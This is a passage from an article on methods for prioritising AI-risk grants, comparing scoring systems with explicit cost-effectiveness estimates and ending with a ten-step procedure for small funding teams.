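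Sceptics say, with some reason, that estimates like this for AI risk are as uncertain as the ratings they replace. Sempere was not surprised that the two answers differed by roughly a factor of ten, and thought the crucial five-point improvement could be under half a point or more than five. Even GiveWell, which mostly evaluates health programmes with far better evidence, calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and does not base recommendations on them alone.

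An explicit estimate at least exposes its assumptions. Readers can find the first error in the GovAI example by checking the arithmetic, and a reader who thinks 12% is far too low can put in 60% and see the answer rise fivefold. Readers can't do either with a score of 4 out of 5 for importance. In 2011, GiveWell investigated a published cost-effectiveness estimate it had been relying on and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100.

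In that case, though, GiveWell had used estimates from the same source for years before it checked one in depth. Explicit assumptions help only if someone has time to examine them. They also don't make the GovAI estimate precise enough to distinguish that grant from another that looks twice as good. But they do let a funder see which assumption matters most and investigate it.

Charity Entrepreneurship, which researches ideas for new charities, uses both methods. According to its *Weighted Factor Model*, which describes its research in 2019 and 2020, scoring had been its main method the year before but then became one of four, alongside cost-effectiveness estimates, expert views and the researchers' own broader assessment. Scores generally got between a quarter and a half of the total weight.

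Charity Entrepreneurship keeps scores partly because asking the same questions about every idea makes the ideas easier to compare. Another reason is what it calls "sandboxing", which means limiting how much each factor can contribute to the total. In a cost-effectiveness estimate, one huge number, such as the size of a population that an intervention has a tiny chance of helping, can outweigh everything else. The limit is useful when that number is a guess, but if the number is real, the limit hides what the funder should care about most. A large disagreement between the two methods is therefore a reason to check the number. Charity Entrepreneurship also admits that scores can make non-numerical judgements look numerical.

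The organisation saves time by working in stages. It first spent 20 minutes on each idea, using all four methods, and then 80 hours on each of the best. At those rates, a first pass through the 105 IAPS areas would take 35 hours, while full reports on all of them would take 8,400 hours, or about four years of one person's work.

According to Charity Entrepreneurship, a pessimistic total is unrealistic if it combines the pessimistic values of all the inputs, though many people calculate it that way. If each of four independent inputs has a 10% chance of being worse than its pessimistic value, all four will be that bad only once in 10,000 cases. Simulation avoids this problem by drawing each input from its own range thousands of times.

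### A procedure for a small team

A team of two or three people with access to outside experts could combine these methods in the following order.

1. Define the target quantity in one sentence, such as the expected number of deaths prevented over ten years by an extra $1 million. Say whether the estimate assumes that developers adopt the results.
2. List interventions that a single grant could fund, merge those that overlap and keep the list short enough to get about ten ratings for each. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, ten give an average with a reliability of about 0.8. The 546 assessments in the IAPS survey would have given 50 areas about eleven each.
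3. Choose criteria that combine into the target quantity, and describe each level of the scale in numbers where possible. Fix the ends of each scale, the formula and the rules for sorting before anyone sees a rating. Ask a few experts to try the questions and explain their answers.
4. Collect ratings independently, and have every rater assess every intervention if possible. Let experts judge what each intervention would do and let the funder decide how to value it, a separation that the Government Analysis Function also recommends. Use different raters for different criteria if there are enough of them.
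5. Remove interventions that miss an essential minimum. If the budget covers ten grants, also remove any that at least ten others clearly dominate.
6. Shrink the remaining scores according to how reliable they are. Then rank them thousands of times, varying the ratings within their margins of error, the weights within a range the funder would accept, and the formula if more than one is defensible.
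7. Sort the interventions into tiers by how often they make the cut. Ask the raters to explain their largest disagreements about the middle tier, and collect more ratings where these could change the decision.
8. Estimate the target quantity for the upper tier and any unresolved cases, with a range for each input. Have a second person check the arithmetic and compare the interventions directly without seeing the estimates. Investigate any that the two methods place far apart.
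9. Choose the grants one at a time, re-estimating the rest after each choice in case they overlap. Check separately for pairs that work only together.
10. Publish the tiers, the range of ranks for each intervention and the anonymous individual ratings. List what nobody rated, and name the assumptions that would change which interventions get funded.
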